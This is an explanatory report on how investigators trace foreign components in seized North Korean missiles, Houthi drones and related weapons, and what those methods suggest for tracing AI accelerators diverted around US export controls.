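# Tracing foreign components in seized weapons, and what it offers for tracing diverted AI chips

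## What a component trace is and who carries it out

A component trace reconstructs a part's sales history from the marks on the part and the records of the companies that made and sold it. Investigators trace foreign electronics in missiles and drones, as well as seized rifles and ammunition, to learn how they reached someone whom an embargo or a licence excluded. Tracing in war zones began as a way to monitor UN arms embargoes. *Weapon Tracing in Conflict Theaters* (Gramizzi, 2014) describes how non-governmental organisations, independent researchers and journalists later took it up alongside the UN's own investigators. A similar problem has since arisen with AI accelerators (also called AI chips), the processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The United States restricts their export, but some still reach buyers in China, and researchers can only estimate how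 many.

### The five steps

A trace has five steps: obtain the item, record its identifiers, ask the maker about it, follow each sale, and corroborate the result with other records. The tracing of components from a ballistic missile that hit Kharkiv, Ukraine, at the start of January 2024 illustrates the early steps.

To trace a component, investigators need access to the item from whoever holds it, such as an army or a customs service. They also need to be able to vouch for where and when it was recovered. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a private British organisation that does much of this work, sends teams to photograph items in person and log the date and coordinates. According to its *FIELD WORK*, CAR does not base investigations on pictures from social media, because their provenance is hard to verify. Such pictures also often leave out the marks inside a device. In Kharkiv, a CAR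 team examined the debris on 27 January and 1 February.

The team then reads the identifiers. An identifier is any mark or stored value that distinguishes an item or its production batch. A serial number identifies one unit, while a lot number or a date code (the week or year of manufacture) identifies only a batch, perhaps thousands of identical parts. The team opens the object up as far as possible and lists the makers and models of its parts, with dates where the marks are legible. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) reports more than 290 foreign components in the Kharkiv missile. They were of 50 models, and their marks linked them to 26 companies in eight jurisdictions. Half of the components had a readable date code, and more than three quarters of those codes fell between 2021 and 2023. A missile can't be assembled before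 its newest part is made, so CAR concluded that this one was assembled no earlier than March 2023. That leaves about ten months in which North Korea built it and handed it over and Russia fired it. CAR could work this out before writing to any manufacturer. However, a date code gives only the earliest possible assembly date, because a part made in 2021 may have sat in a warehouse for two years. The code also doesn't show who bought the part.

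To learn who bought a seized item, investigators send a trace request, a letter asking a manufacturer, distributor or government to whom it sold or transferred the item. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research (CAR), in a briefing covered in WTTL's *Industry cooperation in arms supply tracing*, described a package of all the markings, photographs and context that his teams have gathered. CAR's director, James Bevan, told HuffPost UK in *This British Company Has Tracked Half A Million Illegal Weapons Fuelling Conflicts* that the organisation wants to know who received the weapon first, and works down the chain from there. A reply can also settle whether the item is genuine. When CAR wrote to the Turkish gunmaker Girsan about two pistols bearing its name, the firm recognised one and identified the other as an unlicensed copy. CAR's *A Case For Tracing* puts counterfeits at about two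 per cent of the weapons that it traces, with much higher shares in West Africa and Afghanistan.

Investigators follow each sale by asking the buyer named in the last reply who bought the item next. Between 2015 and 2019, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent 3,087 trace requests and received 1,238 formal replies, or 40 per cent. CAR calls a reply "expansive" if it contains everything asked for or more, "permissive" if it contains enough to continue the trace, and "dissuasive" if it contains nothing usable. Most replies were permissive, and 26 per cent of those led to a request to someone further along the chain. As a very rough illustration, if each party independently had a 40 per cent chance of answering, investigators would get three answers in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Actual response rates vary widely (seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of CAR's requests),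 so investigators can follow a long chain through cooperative countries until a single distributor fails to reply.

In 30 per cent of CAR's attempted traces, the party was willing to help but the records no longer existed, because someone had destroyed or discarded them, the retention period had run out, or the company or state that held them had dissolved. This is largely a problem with old guns. Among 2,578 recovered weapons with a known date of manufacture, 71 per cent were older than the 20 years for which the International Tracing Instrument, a UN agreement, asks states to keep export records. Most of the datable parts in the Kharkiv missile were three years old or less, so expired records should matter much less for them. But the Instrument covers only small arms and light weapons. Electronics companies answer a private investigator's letters voluntarily, and some decline. In 2017 the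 maker of commercial drones that Islamic State had adapted to drop explosives did not give CAR precise sales records, although it had already blocked the drones electronically from flying in Iraq and Syria.

In the corroboration step, investigators check the companies' account of the supply chain against documents and testimony from other sources. Conflict Armament Research uses packaging marks, packing lists and interviews with the people who used the weapons. According to WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, it also keeps a database for comparing an item with others from around the world. Parts from one lot found in two countries suggest a shared supplier, even if no seller has replied. Investigators end up with either an account that doesn't rest on one party's word or a contradiction that sends them back to an earlier link in the chain.

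### The UN panels and Conflict Armament Research

The UN's investigators are panels of experts, small groups of specialists who report to the Security Council committee in charge of a given set of sanctions. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) dates their spread to the 1990s, when the committees found that they could not monitor compliance from New York. A panel on Angola, whose March 2000 report named private companies and sitting heads of state, became a model for later ones. Panel members are consultants, not UN staff, which is supposed to protect their independence. They inspect, interview, search databases and write letters, but they cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, and they follow no common standard for how much evidence is enough.

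The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) shows how much access this amounts to in practice. In the year to July 2025 the panel visited Aden and Ta'izz and inspected goods that the Yemeni government had seized, including dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). It got no access to territory controlled by the Houthis, the armed movement whose supplies it was investigating. Of the 87 official letters it sent, 77 of them to states, 55 (63 per cent) had no answer by mid-August. The panel also had no arms expert until October 2025, after it had finished writing, so its report contains no detailed analysis of arms. The Security Council has since renewed the panel until 15 December 2027 and, according to Libnanews' *Yemen* (2026), asked for six members instead of five, with expertise in maritime safety. The Council also gave itself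 until 11 January 2027 to decide on measures against specific dual-use parts that the panel identifies. Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile* reports that China, with Russian backing, resisted both the list of parts and the larger panel.

The Libya panel has a similar standing. Its mandate runs until August 2027, with reports due in December 2026 and June 2027, according to *Security Council extends sanctions regime on Libya until August 2027* (2026) by UNSMIL, the UN mission in Libya. The resolution that set these dates also allows states to inspect ships they suspect of carrying illicit oil. That power belongs to the states, so the panel depends on them to share what they find.

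The panel on North Korea no longer exists. The Council created it in 2009, after the country's second nuclear test, and it published 20 reports. It relied a good deal on information from governments, which was a weakness. NK News carried the complaint that China and Russia could dismiss a case as mere allegation when it rested on one state's information, and that the panel should stick to what it could verify. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate for another year, with thirteen members voting in favour and China abstaining. Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024) notes that the mandate ran out on 30 April.

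The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024) reports very different reasons from the two sides. Russia's representative argued that the sanctions were out of date and burdened the North Korean population, and that the panel printed biased information and spent its time on trivia. The American representative replied that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. The timing supports the American explanation, because the panel's last report dealt with North Korean arms deliveries to Russia, and three of its experts went to Ukraine in April, in the last weeks of the mandate, to examine the Kharkiv missile. Still, this is an inference about motive, and Russia had also asked for an expiry date on the sanctions themselves, which suggests that it wanted more than the end of the panel.

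The sanctions remain legally binding on all UN members. In October 2024 eleven states formed a substitute for the panel outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which Russia can't veto. Its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), addresses much of what the panel would have investigated. But many of the report's central claims have no source except an unnamed "participating state", so the old complaint about single-state information applies even more strongly to the new team.

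CAR gets access by invitation from whoever holds the weapons, without needing a Security Council vote. It depends on funders that include the European Union and several governments. Since 2011 it has documented more than 600,000 weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items in 28 conflict areas. Its teams see only what their hosts let them see, which in Ukraine means what Ukraine has recovered. CAR does no undercover work. It traces only a portion of what it documents, partly because some items are untraceable and partly to avoid sending governments and manufacturers too many tracing requests.

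### Origin, last buyer and violation

A trace can support a finding about where a part was made, who last bought it, or who broke a rule. Each finding needs different evidence, but readers of news coverage, and sometimes its writers, tend to confuse them.

Where a part was made is the easiest thing to establish, often directly from its marks, but this information is more limited than it sounds. Three quarters of the components in the Kharkiv missile have links to companies incorporated in the United States. An American brand on a chip doesn't mean that it was made in the United States, since many American firms have their chips made in Asia, or that an American company sold it to North Korea. Conflict Armament Research cautions in its work that, unless it specifies otherwise, naming a manufacturer, distributor or intended user implies no wrongdoing.

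Investigators use replies to trace requests to identify the part's last buyer. Strictly, this means the last documented buyer, which may have been the smuggler, an ordinary wholesaler that resold the part in good faith, or a victim of theft.

To show who broke a rule, investigators need a rule that applied to a particular party at the time of the transfer, and often evidence of what that party knew. They can establish a violation without the sales history of the components. According to press reports cited by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, UN experts who went to Ukraine found that the Kharkiv missile was a North Korean Hwasong-11 and that its transfer to Russia violated the arms embargo. The experts needed to know the missile's origin and the terms of the embargo, but not who had sold North Korea any of the electronics inside. Conversely, a complete sales history of a cheap commercial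 component may show no violation until the last sale, because the earlier sellers needed no licence.

### From chip to server, and what "diverted" means

An accelerator's sales history covers several layers of hardware. Nvidia designs the H100 and its successor, the B200, but other companies manufacture them. A foundry, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, makes the silicon, and a packaging plant joins it to stacks of fast memory. The packaged chip is then mounted on a circuit board with its power supply and connectors. Some boards are cards that slot into an ordinary server, and others are modules that sit in groups of eight on a larger board. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro installs the boards in a chassis with conventional processors, networking and cooling. It sells the finished machine, directly or through distributors, to a cloud company, a laboratory or a reseller.

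This matters for tracing because the product being sold changes along the supply chain. The designer may know which server maker received a particular module, but the server maker knows which machine the module went into and who bought that machine. An investigator might find a complete server, a loose board or a bare chip, and would have to start with a different company in each case. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023) describes the US controls as covering both advanced integrated circuits and the computer products that contain them.

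The US Department of Commerce introduced these controls on 7 October 2022, aiming them mainly at China. It widened them a year later after seeing Chinese entities use third countries to divert or access restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes the 2023 version, under which a chip needs a licence if it exceeds a threshold for either total performance or performance density. The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from getting round the rule with a larger number of smaller chips. Officials review applications for China, and for other countries under a US arms embargo, with a presumption of denial. The licence requirement also covers foreign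 subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. A rule of November 2026 formally repealed it and extended licensing to further countries and to some remote use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

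Diversion is the movement of goods to a user or place that the declared sale or licence did not allow. For an AI chip, it usually means that the chip has reached China, Hong Kong or Macau, or a company headquartered there, without the required US licence. That requirement is one country's export law, whereas the weapons panels work from Security Council measures that bind every UN member, so evidence of a diverted chip does not necessarily show that a state has broken an international obligation. Remote use is separate from diversion of hardware. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that before the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could rent time on restricted chips in data centres abroad. A physical trace would have found all of those chips at their declared addresses.

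## Foreign parts in North Korean rocket and missile debris

*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), by Hayes with Conflict Armament Research (CAR), reports that investigators have found no sign that North Korea makes its own microchips for its weapons. The country has to obtain them abroad, despite being under UN sanctions over its nuclear and missile programmes since 2006. Investigators have had a chance to find out how it does this from three sets of debris, two from rockets that fell into the sea in 2012 and 2016 and one from the missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024.

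### The Unha-3 rocket of December 2012

North Korea launched its Unha-3 rocket on 12 December 2012, and South Korea salvaged debris from it later that month. The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea then tried to work out how the country had bought the rocket's foreign parts, and reported its results in *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014).

The panel identified the country of manufacture for all 14 types of foreign part and had enough information to identify the makers. Only a few parts had readable serial numbers, because the others had never had one or were too badly damaged. The panel wrote to the six governments concerned. Four answered in detail, Switzerland promised to share more once it had finished its own investigation, and the United States had not replied by the time the panel reported.

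| How far the panel got | Parts |
|---|---|
| Buyer identified | Five British pressure transmitters |
| Year of the maker's sale, but no buyer | Two British temperature transmitters |
| Stopped by "insufficient identifiers" | One British resistor; two memory chips from American and South Korean makers |
| Reused parts of old Soviet Scud missiles | Four pressure switches; one connector between rocket stages |
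| Date of manufacture only | Four Soviet ball bearings (possibly from the 1980s); one Chinese camera (2008) |
| Maker only | Four Swiss voltage converters; four Chinese interference filters; Chinese cable; an American video decoder, an American programmable chip and about 30 American amplifiers |

The video decoder, a chip that turns a camera's signal into digital data, is typical of the last row. The panel knew that an American company had made it but recorded nothing about its sale. A reply from Washington might not have helped much. The panel explained that most of these supply chains were hard to identify because the parts were widely available, had many uses and lacked unique identifiers. If a company has sold an unnumbered amplifier to thousands of customers, its sales records can only provide a list of thousands of possible sources.

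The South Korean memory chips had the same problem. The panel could establish only that they dated from between 2003 and 2010, a very wide range for a part in a rocket that flew in 2012. The range probably reflects how long the makers kept the model in production.

Only the pressure transmitters, which are sensors that report the pressure in a tank or pipe as an electrical signal, were traced to a buyer. Their British manufacturer told the panel that it had sold them in November 2006 and April 2010 to a company registered in Taiwan that was already known for illicit exports to North Korea. The panel did not describe any record of how the sensors got from this company to North Korea, so the trace is convincing only because of the company's history.

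Every manufacturer the panel contacted denied having sold such items to North Korean entities. These denials are quite plausible, even though companies would make them in any case. A buyer can get off-the-shelf parts over the counter or through a middleman in a third country, and the panel concluded that North Korea prefers to buy them this way.

### Why most of the parts broke no sanction

The UN embargo on missile technology relies largely on lists that define prohibited goods by technical specification. Almost everything in the Unha-3 was an ordinary commercial item that met none of those specifications. The closest match was the ball bearings from the turbopumps that feed the rocket's four motors. The list has four criteria for a prohibited bearing (tolerance, inner diameter, outer diameter and width), and these bearings met some but not all of them. The panel added that another item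 might fall under a newer version of the list, which had begun to cover some connectors used between rocket stages. NK News' *Parts from U.S., UK and SK in North Korean rocket* reported no contravention, with the possible exception of one type of item.

A specification broad enough to cover the memory chips would also have covered much of the world's trade in consumer electronics. The Security Council instead included a catch-all provision in Resolution 2094 in 2013, after the Unha-3 had flown. The provision applies to any item that could contribute to the prohibited programmes, whether or not it is on a list. The panel wrote in early 2014 that it knew of no case in which a state had used the provision to stop a transfer. The Council made the catch-all legally binding in 2016.

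A catch-all has its own weakness, which is that the exporter has to know or suspect where the goods will end up. National rules have the same difficulty. Under American rules, a company can export the least sensitive class of electronics without a licence unless the goods are going to an embargoed country, a user of concern or a prohibited use. A sale to a wholesaler in Hong Kong that doesn't mention North Korea raises none of these flags. When CAR later wrote to the makers of parts found in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons, Hayes notes, companies and governments often replied that the parts had not been under export control when sold. (Western governments have since drawn up a list of priority goods from debris in Ukraine.)

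### The rocket of February 2016

North Korea launched another satellite rocket on 7 February 2016. This time, an explosion broke the first stage into more than 270 fragments after it separated. According to the UN Panel of Experts (2017), the explosion was meant to scatter the debris so that nobody could collect and analyse it. Searchers still retrieved pieces of the first stage and of the fairing, the shell that protects the payload. A member state that the panel did not name judged the rocket identical to the Unha-3. The debris had the blue "3" of the older rocket's name under a later coat of paint.

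The foreign ball bearings also had the same engraved Cyrillic characters as those from 2012. The panel identified the manufacturer of the camera's electrical filter as Beijing East Exhibition High-Tech Technology and had the filter's serial number. Only the company could use that number to look up the buyer, and it did not reply when the panel asked, so the number did not help trace the filter.

The pressure transmitters were the same British model as before, but they had come by a different route. The manufacturer's distributor in China had sold them to a company in Beijing, which resold them to Beijing Xinjianteng Century Technical Technology. That company could not identify the next buyer and told the panel that the transmitters had been sold in an electronics market.

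The panel traced the 2016 transmitters through more companies than the 2012 ones but learned less. In 2012, the only buyer it found already had a record of supplying North Korea. In 2016, it found three successive sellers, any of which may have been an ordinary business, and then an anonymous customer. The number of companies identified is therefore a poor measure of how useful a trace is.

The panel took the new route as evidence that North Korea could diversify its suppliers, even for a single component. This is reasonable, but the panel gave no dates for the Beijing sales. North Korea may have switched suppliers after the panel exposed the Taiwanese company, or it may have been using both routes all along. Which of these happened matters a lot for judging whether exposing a supplier does any good.

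### Identifying the Kharkiv missile

The Russian attack on Kharkiv on the morning of 2 January 2024 killed three people and injured more than 60, according to the local outlet Gwara Media. Law enforcement officers seized a fragment of one of the missiles. Within days the regional prosecutor's office showed pieces to the press and said North Korea might have supplied the weapon.

CAR's investigators examined the rocket motor and tail section on 10 and 11 January, before they turned to the electronics. Conflict Armament Research's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) gives the grounds on which they identified the missile:

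- The jet vane actuators, which steer the missile by deflecting its exhaust, differed in size, shape and construction from those of the Iskander, the Russian missile that it most resembles.
- The front of the motor had a disc with 20 evenly spaced bolts, matching official North Korean photographs from the February 11 plant, where the missiles are reportedly assembled.
- Someone had written a Korean character by hand on a barometer.
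- Several parts had the mark "112".

The tail section was also 110 centimetres across, compared with about 95 for an Iskander. CAR concluded that the missile was North Korean and probably either a KN-23 or a KN-24 (North Korea calls them the Hwasong-11A and Hwasong-11B). It could not tell which from the remnants.

Reuters' *Exclusive-UN experts say North Korea missile landed in Ukraine's Kharkiv* (2024) describes the 32-page report that the three UN experts who visited Ukraine in April submitted to the Security Council's sanctions committee on April 25. The experts identified the missile as a Hwasong-11 and found no evidence that Russia had made it. They wrote that they could not independently identify the launch site or who had fired the missile. Ukrainian trajectory data put the launch inside Russia. If Russian forces had control of the missile there, the experts said, this "would probably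 indicate procurement by nationals of the Russian Federation".

The experts had therefore checked the missile's origin themselves, but their finding about Russia depended on Ukrainian data and on an assumption about who controlled the missile. Summaries can easily omit that assumption. Security Council Report, for example, says the experts observed that Russian nationals appeared to have procured the missile. The case against North Korea does not depend on who launched the missile, because the embargo bans North Korea from exporting any missiles. A North Korean missile in Kharkiv is therefore strong evidence of a violation.

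Russia and North Korea have denied any arms transfers. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *UN experts say debris from North Korean missile found in Ukraine* (2024) reports that the Russian state agency TASS tried to discredit the experts' report by citing a source at the UN. CAR's executive director, Jonah Leff, presented the physical evidence to the Security Council in June 2024 and called it irrefutable. ABC News' *Research expert tells UN it has 'irrefutably' established missile debris in Ukraine* reports that Russia dismissed "baseless accusations" and that North Korea called the meeting "an extremely brazen act".

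A better defence would be that Russia had built the missiles itself, perhaps from a shared design. Engineers working for Ukraine's defence ministry addressed this in a laboratory study, which the ministry announced in April 2026. *North Korean missiles used in Ukraine strikes aren't just Russian copies* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that they found seven similarities between the debris and photographs from North Korean factories, including the number of bolt holes that hold the nozzle. The North Korean missiles used a weaker fuel and needed engines one and a half times as long to reach a comparable range. The engineers thought North Korea had refined an early version of the Iskander rather than producing the missile under a Russian licence. They also said no other country makes a missile 110 centimetres in diameter, and that the KN-24 measures about 100. If those figures are right, the missile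 CAR examined in January 2024 was a KN-23.

Ukraine is a party to the war and wants allies to treat North Korean missiles as their problem too. *North Korea has fired around 150 ballistic missiles at Ukraine* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service showed components from one to the speaker of Japan's lower house and argued that the same weapons threaten Japan. CAR and the UN experts both worked on debris that Ukraine had collected, so none of the three examinations is fully independent of Ukrainian custody. But the reference photographs came from North Korea, and CAR's own staff handled the objects it measured. By spring 2025 CAR had documented ten such missiles. Open-source analysts had counted at least 64 munitions shipments from North Korea to Russia between September 2023 and March 2025, and these were especially frequent in the months before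 the Kharkiv attack. It is very hard to explain all of this evidence as a mistake or a plant.

### The electronics and their date codes

Conflict Armament Research found most of the Kharkiv missile's 290-odd foreign components in its navigation system. The 26 companies linked to them have their headquarters in China, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States. Three quarters of the components are linked to American companies, 16 per cent to European ones and 9 per cent to Asian ones. Across all the North Korean missiles that CAR had documented in Ukraine by April 2025, 48 per cent of components bore the marks of US-owned companies. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, and investigators can only count what survives an impact, so neither three quarters nor 48 per cent is a reliable estimate of the American share of the components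 North Korea buys.

The dates are more informative, because they limit both when North Korea bought the parts and when it assembled the missile. It assembled the missile no earlier than March 2023, so the newest parts must have gone from the factory to North Korea and into a finished missile in the ten months before the attack.

The other date codes give looser limits. Roughly 145 of the components had a readable code, and the share dated 2021 to 2023 implies that North Korea obtained about 110 of the parts in this missile in 2021 or later, some fifteen years after the sanctions began. Those parts cannot have come from a stockpile built up before the embargo, and they entered the country when the binding catch-all of 2016 was already in force, unlike the parts in the Unha-3. The half without a readable code could be of any age.

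The British maker of the temperature transmitters in the Unha-3 sold them in 2011, so North Korea can't have finished the rocket before then. A sales record gives a tighter limit than a date code because it excludes the time the part spent in the manufacturer's stock.

The gap between the limit and the true date varies widely. In an Iranian Shahed 136 drone that Ukraine recovered on 22 April 2023, CAR found a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January that year, so the part went from factory to battlefield in little more than three months. By contrast, one of the parts that CAR traced from North Korean missiles documented in 2024 dated from November 2017. Its code alone would allow for a purchase at any time in the following six years.

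The method also depends on the marks being genuine. CAR has confirmed with manufacturers that some of the components it finds in Ukraine are counterfeit, and a counterfeiter who relabels an old chip can print any date on it. A few false codes wouldn't change the conclusion that most of the dated parts were recent, because it is based on many codes. They could more easily make the March 2023 limit wrong, since it depends on the newest codes and perhaps on a single one. CAR published a chart of the production years but withheld markings on some of the parts it photographed, so outsiders can't fully check the calculation.

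Marks on the wreckage offer a second way to date the missile. In January 2024, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) was unsure whether "112" referred to the February 11 plant or to the year 112 in North Korea's Juche calendar, which corresponds to 2023. CAR's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) covers the remains of four more missiles, from attacks that July and August. Two actuators from the missile used on 18 August were marked "113". A factory's name wouldn't go up by one in a new year, so CAR read the marks as dates. The first missile's "112" would then mean 2023, which agrees with the limit from the foreign components.

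North Korea stamped the Juche marks on its own parts, so they date its production directly, whereas date codes only set the earliest possible date. The missile of 18 August went from production to use in under eight months.

CAR also found components with 2023 production marks in this later group. It refers to components "produced in 2023 and 2024", but the only 2024 mark it describes in detail is on the North Korean actuators. The clearest evidence of foreign parts from 2024 is Hayes's more general statement that Iran and North Korea had obtained foreign components made as recently as that year. Ukrainian officials showed CNN guidance systems with critical parts, some made in 2023, from nine Western manufacturers, according to Ukrinform's *N. Korean missiles launched by Russia containing components made in U.S., Europe*. Either way, the supply continued after the Kharkiv attack drew attention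 to it.

### How far the missile traces got

The most detailed sales history that CAR has published comes from three later missiles, one documented in March 2024 and two in September. Their navigation systems contained two components from the same company in the European Union. The company cooperated, and CAR established that the company had legally exported the parts, in several consignments, to a distributor in Hong Kong. One part was made in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and the company shipped each the month after production.

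For the missile documented in March, the recorded customers beyond Hong Kong were three wholesalers in China. Hayes calls them A, B and C because CAR doesn't name them. Wholesaler A had taken part in China-North Korea trade shows since at least 2009, and the former North Korean leader Kim Jong-il reportedly visited the company in the mid-2000s. Wholesaler B was a customer for the components found in March and those found in September.

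Like the history of the Taiwanese company in the Unha-3 case, A's history shows that the company had North Korean contacts, which many legitimate traders near the border also have. The lead on B comes from comparing several recoveries, and it gets stronger each time parts from another missile are traced to B. But a wholesaler with a large share of the market in these parts would also appear often, so it would help to know how much B sells to everyone else. Neither lead includes a record of a sale to North Korea. CAR found no evidence that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew of or took part in the transactions it investigated.

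CAR had many more parts to work with than the UN panel. Between February 2022 and April 2025 it sent more than 1,500 trace requests to the makers of parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean missiles and drones. With that many parts, investigators can look for companies that recur across unrelated supply chains, even when each chain is incomplete. The panel had two rockets, and it traced only one part, a pressure sensor, through a sale in both. The sensor had taken a different route each time.

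Ukraine's studies have added little about the sellers. Știrile ProTV's *Ce s-a găsit în rachetele nord-coreene* reports that the country's military intelligence service announced in late 2024 that it had identified components from companies in China, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The defence ministry's study of April 2026 found civilian-grade parts from leading brands in the control units, along with soldering that the engineers compared to work from 50 years ago. The ministry said that North Korea apparently buys such chips to get round sanctions, but this does not show who sells them.

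One manufacturer has explained why it couldn't answer that question. In December 2024 CAR found a signal relay in a North Korean missile, and the following month traced it to a company in the European Union. The company described its efforts to comply with sanctions. It also said it mass-produces the relay without serial numbers for many civilian industries and sells through several distributors. It said it has no effective way to see or control later sales, including those online.

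## Tracing Houthi drones and arms found in Libya

Investigators already knew who had built the North Korean missiles, but in Yemen they had to work out who built the weapons as well as who supplied the parts. The Houthis, who have been fighting a Saudi-led coalition since March 2015, say they make their own drones. A 2015 Security Council resolution prohibits arms transfers to them, so it matters whether a drone entered Yemen as a finished weapon or as commercial parts.

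### Seven drones with related serial numbers

Conflict Armament Research's *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017) covers seven drones and a loose engine collected by the Presidential Guard of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a member of the coalition. One drone crash-landed near Aden's airport on 16 November 2016. Eleven days later the Guard stopped a truck in Marib governorate carrying the other six, partly assembled, which had reportedly come overland from Oman. The engine came from an attack in Marib. All seven drones were Qasef-1s, which the Houthis crash into the radars of Patriot air defence batteries. On 26 February 2017 the Houthis displayed an identical drone and claimed to have designed and built it.

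Each drone had a serial number printed on its fuselage and wings, and corresponding numbers handwritten on internal parts. Four of the serial numbers were 22-122-33, 34, 38 and 39. Number 38 was on the truck in Marib, and number 39 crashed near Aden. As a rough illustration, four different numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100 would fall within a span of seven only about once in 2,000 draws. The other three drones had numbers in a slightly different format and are not part of this sequence.

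The drones also had batch codes. Those on the truck ran from B1 to B6 without a gap, while the Aden drone was A5 and the loose engine was A7. CAR concluded that the drones had arrived in two shipments. If the A batch also started at 1, it had at least seven units, and CAR saw only two of them.

CAR could not identify the producer from these numbers alone, so it compared the drones with a family of known origin, the Ababil-II made by the Iranian company HESA. The Qasef-1 was nearly identical in design and construction, and Iranian Ababil-II variants also have serial numbers starting with "22-". The shared prefix could easily be a coincidence by itself, but that is much less likely given the matching construction. CAR also cited the truck's journey through Oman, a known smuggling route. This is its weakest evidence, because the account of the seizure came from confidential government sources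 and the UAE was at war with the Houthis. Still, the Houthis' own exhibition leaves no doubt that they had such drones.

The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen reached a similar conclusion in January 2018. According to CSIS's *UN Report Confirms Houthi Missiles of Iranian Origin*, the panel found that missile remnants and drones of Iranian origin had entered Yemen after the embargo began, and that Iran was in non-compliance because it had failed to prevent their supply.

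### Parts in common

All seven Qasef-1 drones that CAR examined had a "Model V10" vertical gyroscope, which helps a drone track its orientation. The gyroscopes had no maker's name, but they had serial numbers, which ranged from 1233 to 2218. An eighth V10, number 2301, came from another Iranian drone, an Ababil-3 that Islamic State took from an Iranian-backed force and displayed in Iraq.

Someone quoted in Popular Science's *Iran built a guided missile in a drone's body* said the numbers were close because the units came from a single purchase order, but called this an assumption. It is a fairly shaky one, because the Yemeni numbers alone span almost a thousand units and the order would have to have been very large. PBS's *Devices found in missiles, Yemen drones link Iran to attacks* gives a more cautious reading, that one manufacturer built all the units.

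The Iraqi gyroscope is also poorly documented. Conflict Armament Research cited a photograph on Twitter, although it normally avoids basing investigations on social media images. Later finds are better documented. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen reported in January 2020 that it had repeatedly inspected V10s in the debris of two families of Houthi drone, the Qasef and the Samad. The panel also found one in a missile that the US Navy seized from a dhow in the Arabian Sea in November 2019.

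A shared engine is much weaker evidence of a common producer than an unbranded gyroscope that CAR already knew from an Iranian drone. The Qasef-1 that crashed near Aden had the same model of engine as the drone used in the Marib attack, a two-cylinder petrol engine from the Chinese company Mile HaoXiang. The company answered CAR's trace request within two weeks. It said it sold through dealers and that its engines were also available on eBay, Alibaba and Taobao. It kept no records of serial numbers and suspected that this engine was a counterfeit. If anyone can buy an engine online, two drones can easily have the same one without having the same producer.

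Shared parts also became weaker evidence of a common factory as the Houthis learned to build more themselves. Al Arabiya English's *Yemen's Houthis making more lethal drones with Iranian components* (2020) quotes Conflict Armament Research's (CAR's) judgement that they seem to have begun making some parts of at least one type of drone in 2018. By January 2020 the panel believed that the Houthis were building the Qasef and Samad families on their own territory, using local fibreglass and imported engines and electronics. A V10 in one of these later drones therefore points to a common gyroscope supplier, but no longer to a common drone factory. CAR's *Evolution of UAVs Employed by Houthi Forces in Yemen* (2020) adds that many of the drone components were identical or similar to those in improvised bombs from Yemen. This suggests that the same purchasing network supplied both.

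Even a firm match between weapons doesn't show who fired them. On 14 September 2019 at least 25 drones and cruise missiles attacked Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais. The Houthis claimed responsibility. The panel recognised the weapon types from earlier attacks on Saudi Arabia. It also found small metal cubes in the damaged pipes at Khurais, the same as those in the warhead of a missile on the dhow, which had been heading for Yemen.

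But the panel doubted that the weapons could have flown so far. It measured the drone's main fuel tank at 25 litres, enough for about three hours of flight, and estimated a maximum range of 540 to 630 kilometres. A second tank, which one member state reported but the panel had not seen, would have raised the range to 900 kilometres at most. The panel put the cruise missile's range at about 800 kilometres. Houthi territory was 1,000 to 1,200 kilometres away, and the impact points showed that the weapons had come from the north. The panel concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack.

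### A German engine and a Czech turbojet

In 2018 the panel inspected the debris of two early Samad drones with German engines. UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2019) gives the engines' serial numbers, 1561517 B and 1561528 B, and the maker, 3W-Modellmotoren Weinhold of Hanau. Documents the panel obtained showed that both engines were part of a shipment of 21 exported in June 2015 to Eurowings Aviation and Consultancy in Athens. At that point, the panel did not consider the export a violation of the Yemen embargo.

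A year later the panel had traced the engines beyond Greece, through Turkey, to Giti Reslan Kala, a logistics company that received them on behalf of Tafe Gostar Atlas in Tehran. The panel published the delivery note to Greece, the manufacturer's packing list with an engine number, and the packing list and air waybill for the re-export to Iran. These records matter more because someone had obliterated the number on one of the engines.

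The panel's second report dates the export from Germany to July 2015, not June. McElroy (2020), in *Germany Stops Iran Buying Mini-Engines After They Were Found in Houthi Drones*, reports that 42 engines went through Athens to Tehran that year, twice the panel's number. There may have been a second shipment, or one of the counts may be wrong. No published record covers the roughly three years between the engines' arrival in Tehran and their appearance in debris in Yemen. The trace shows that an Iranian company bought the engines. Someone in Iran probably passed them on, since the Houthis ended up with them, but the trace doesn't identify that person.

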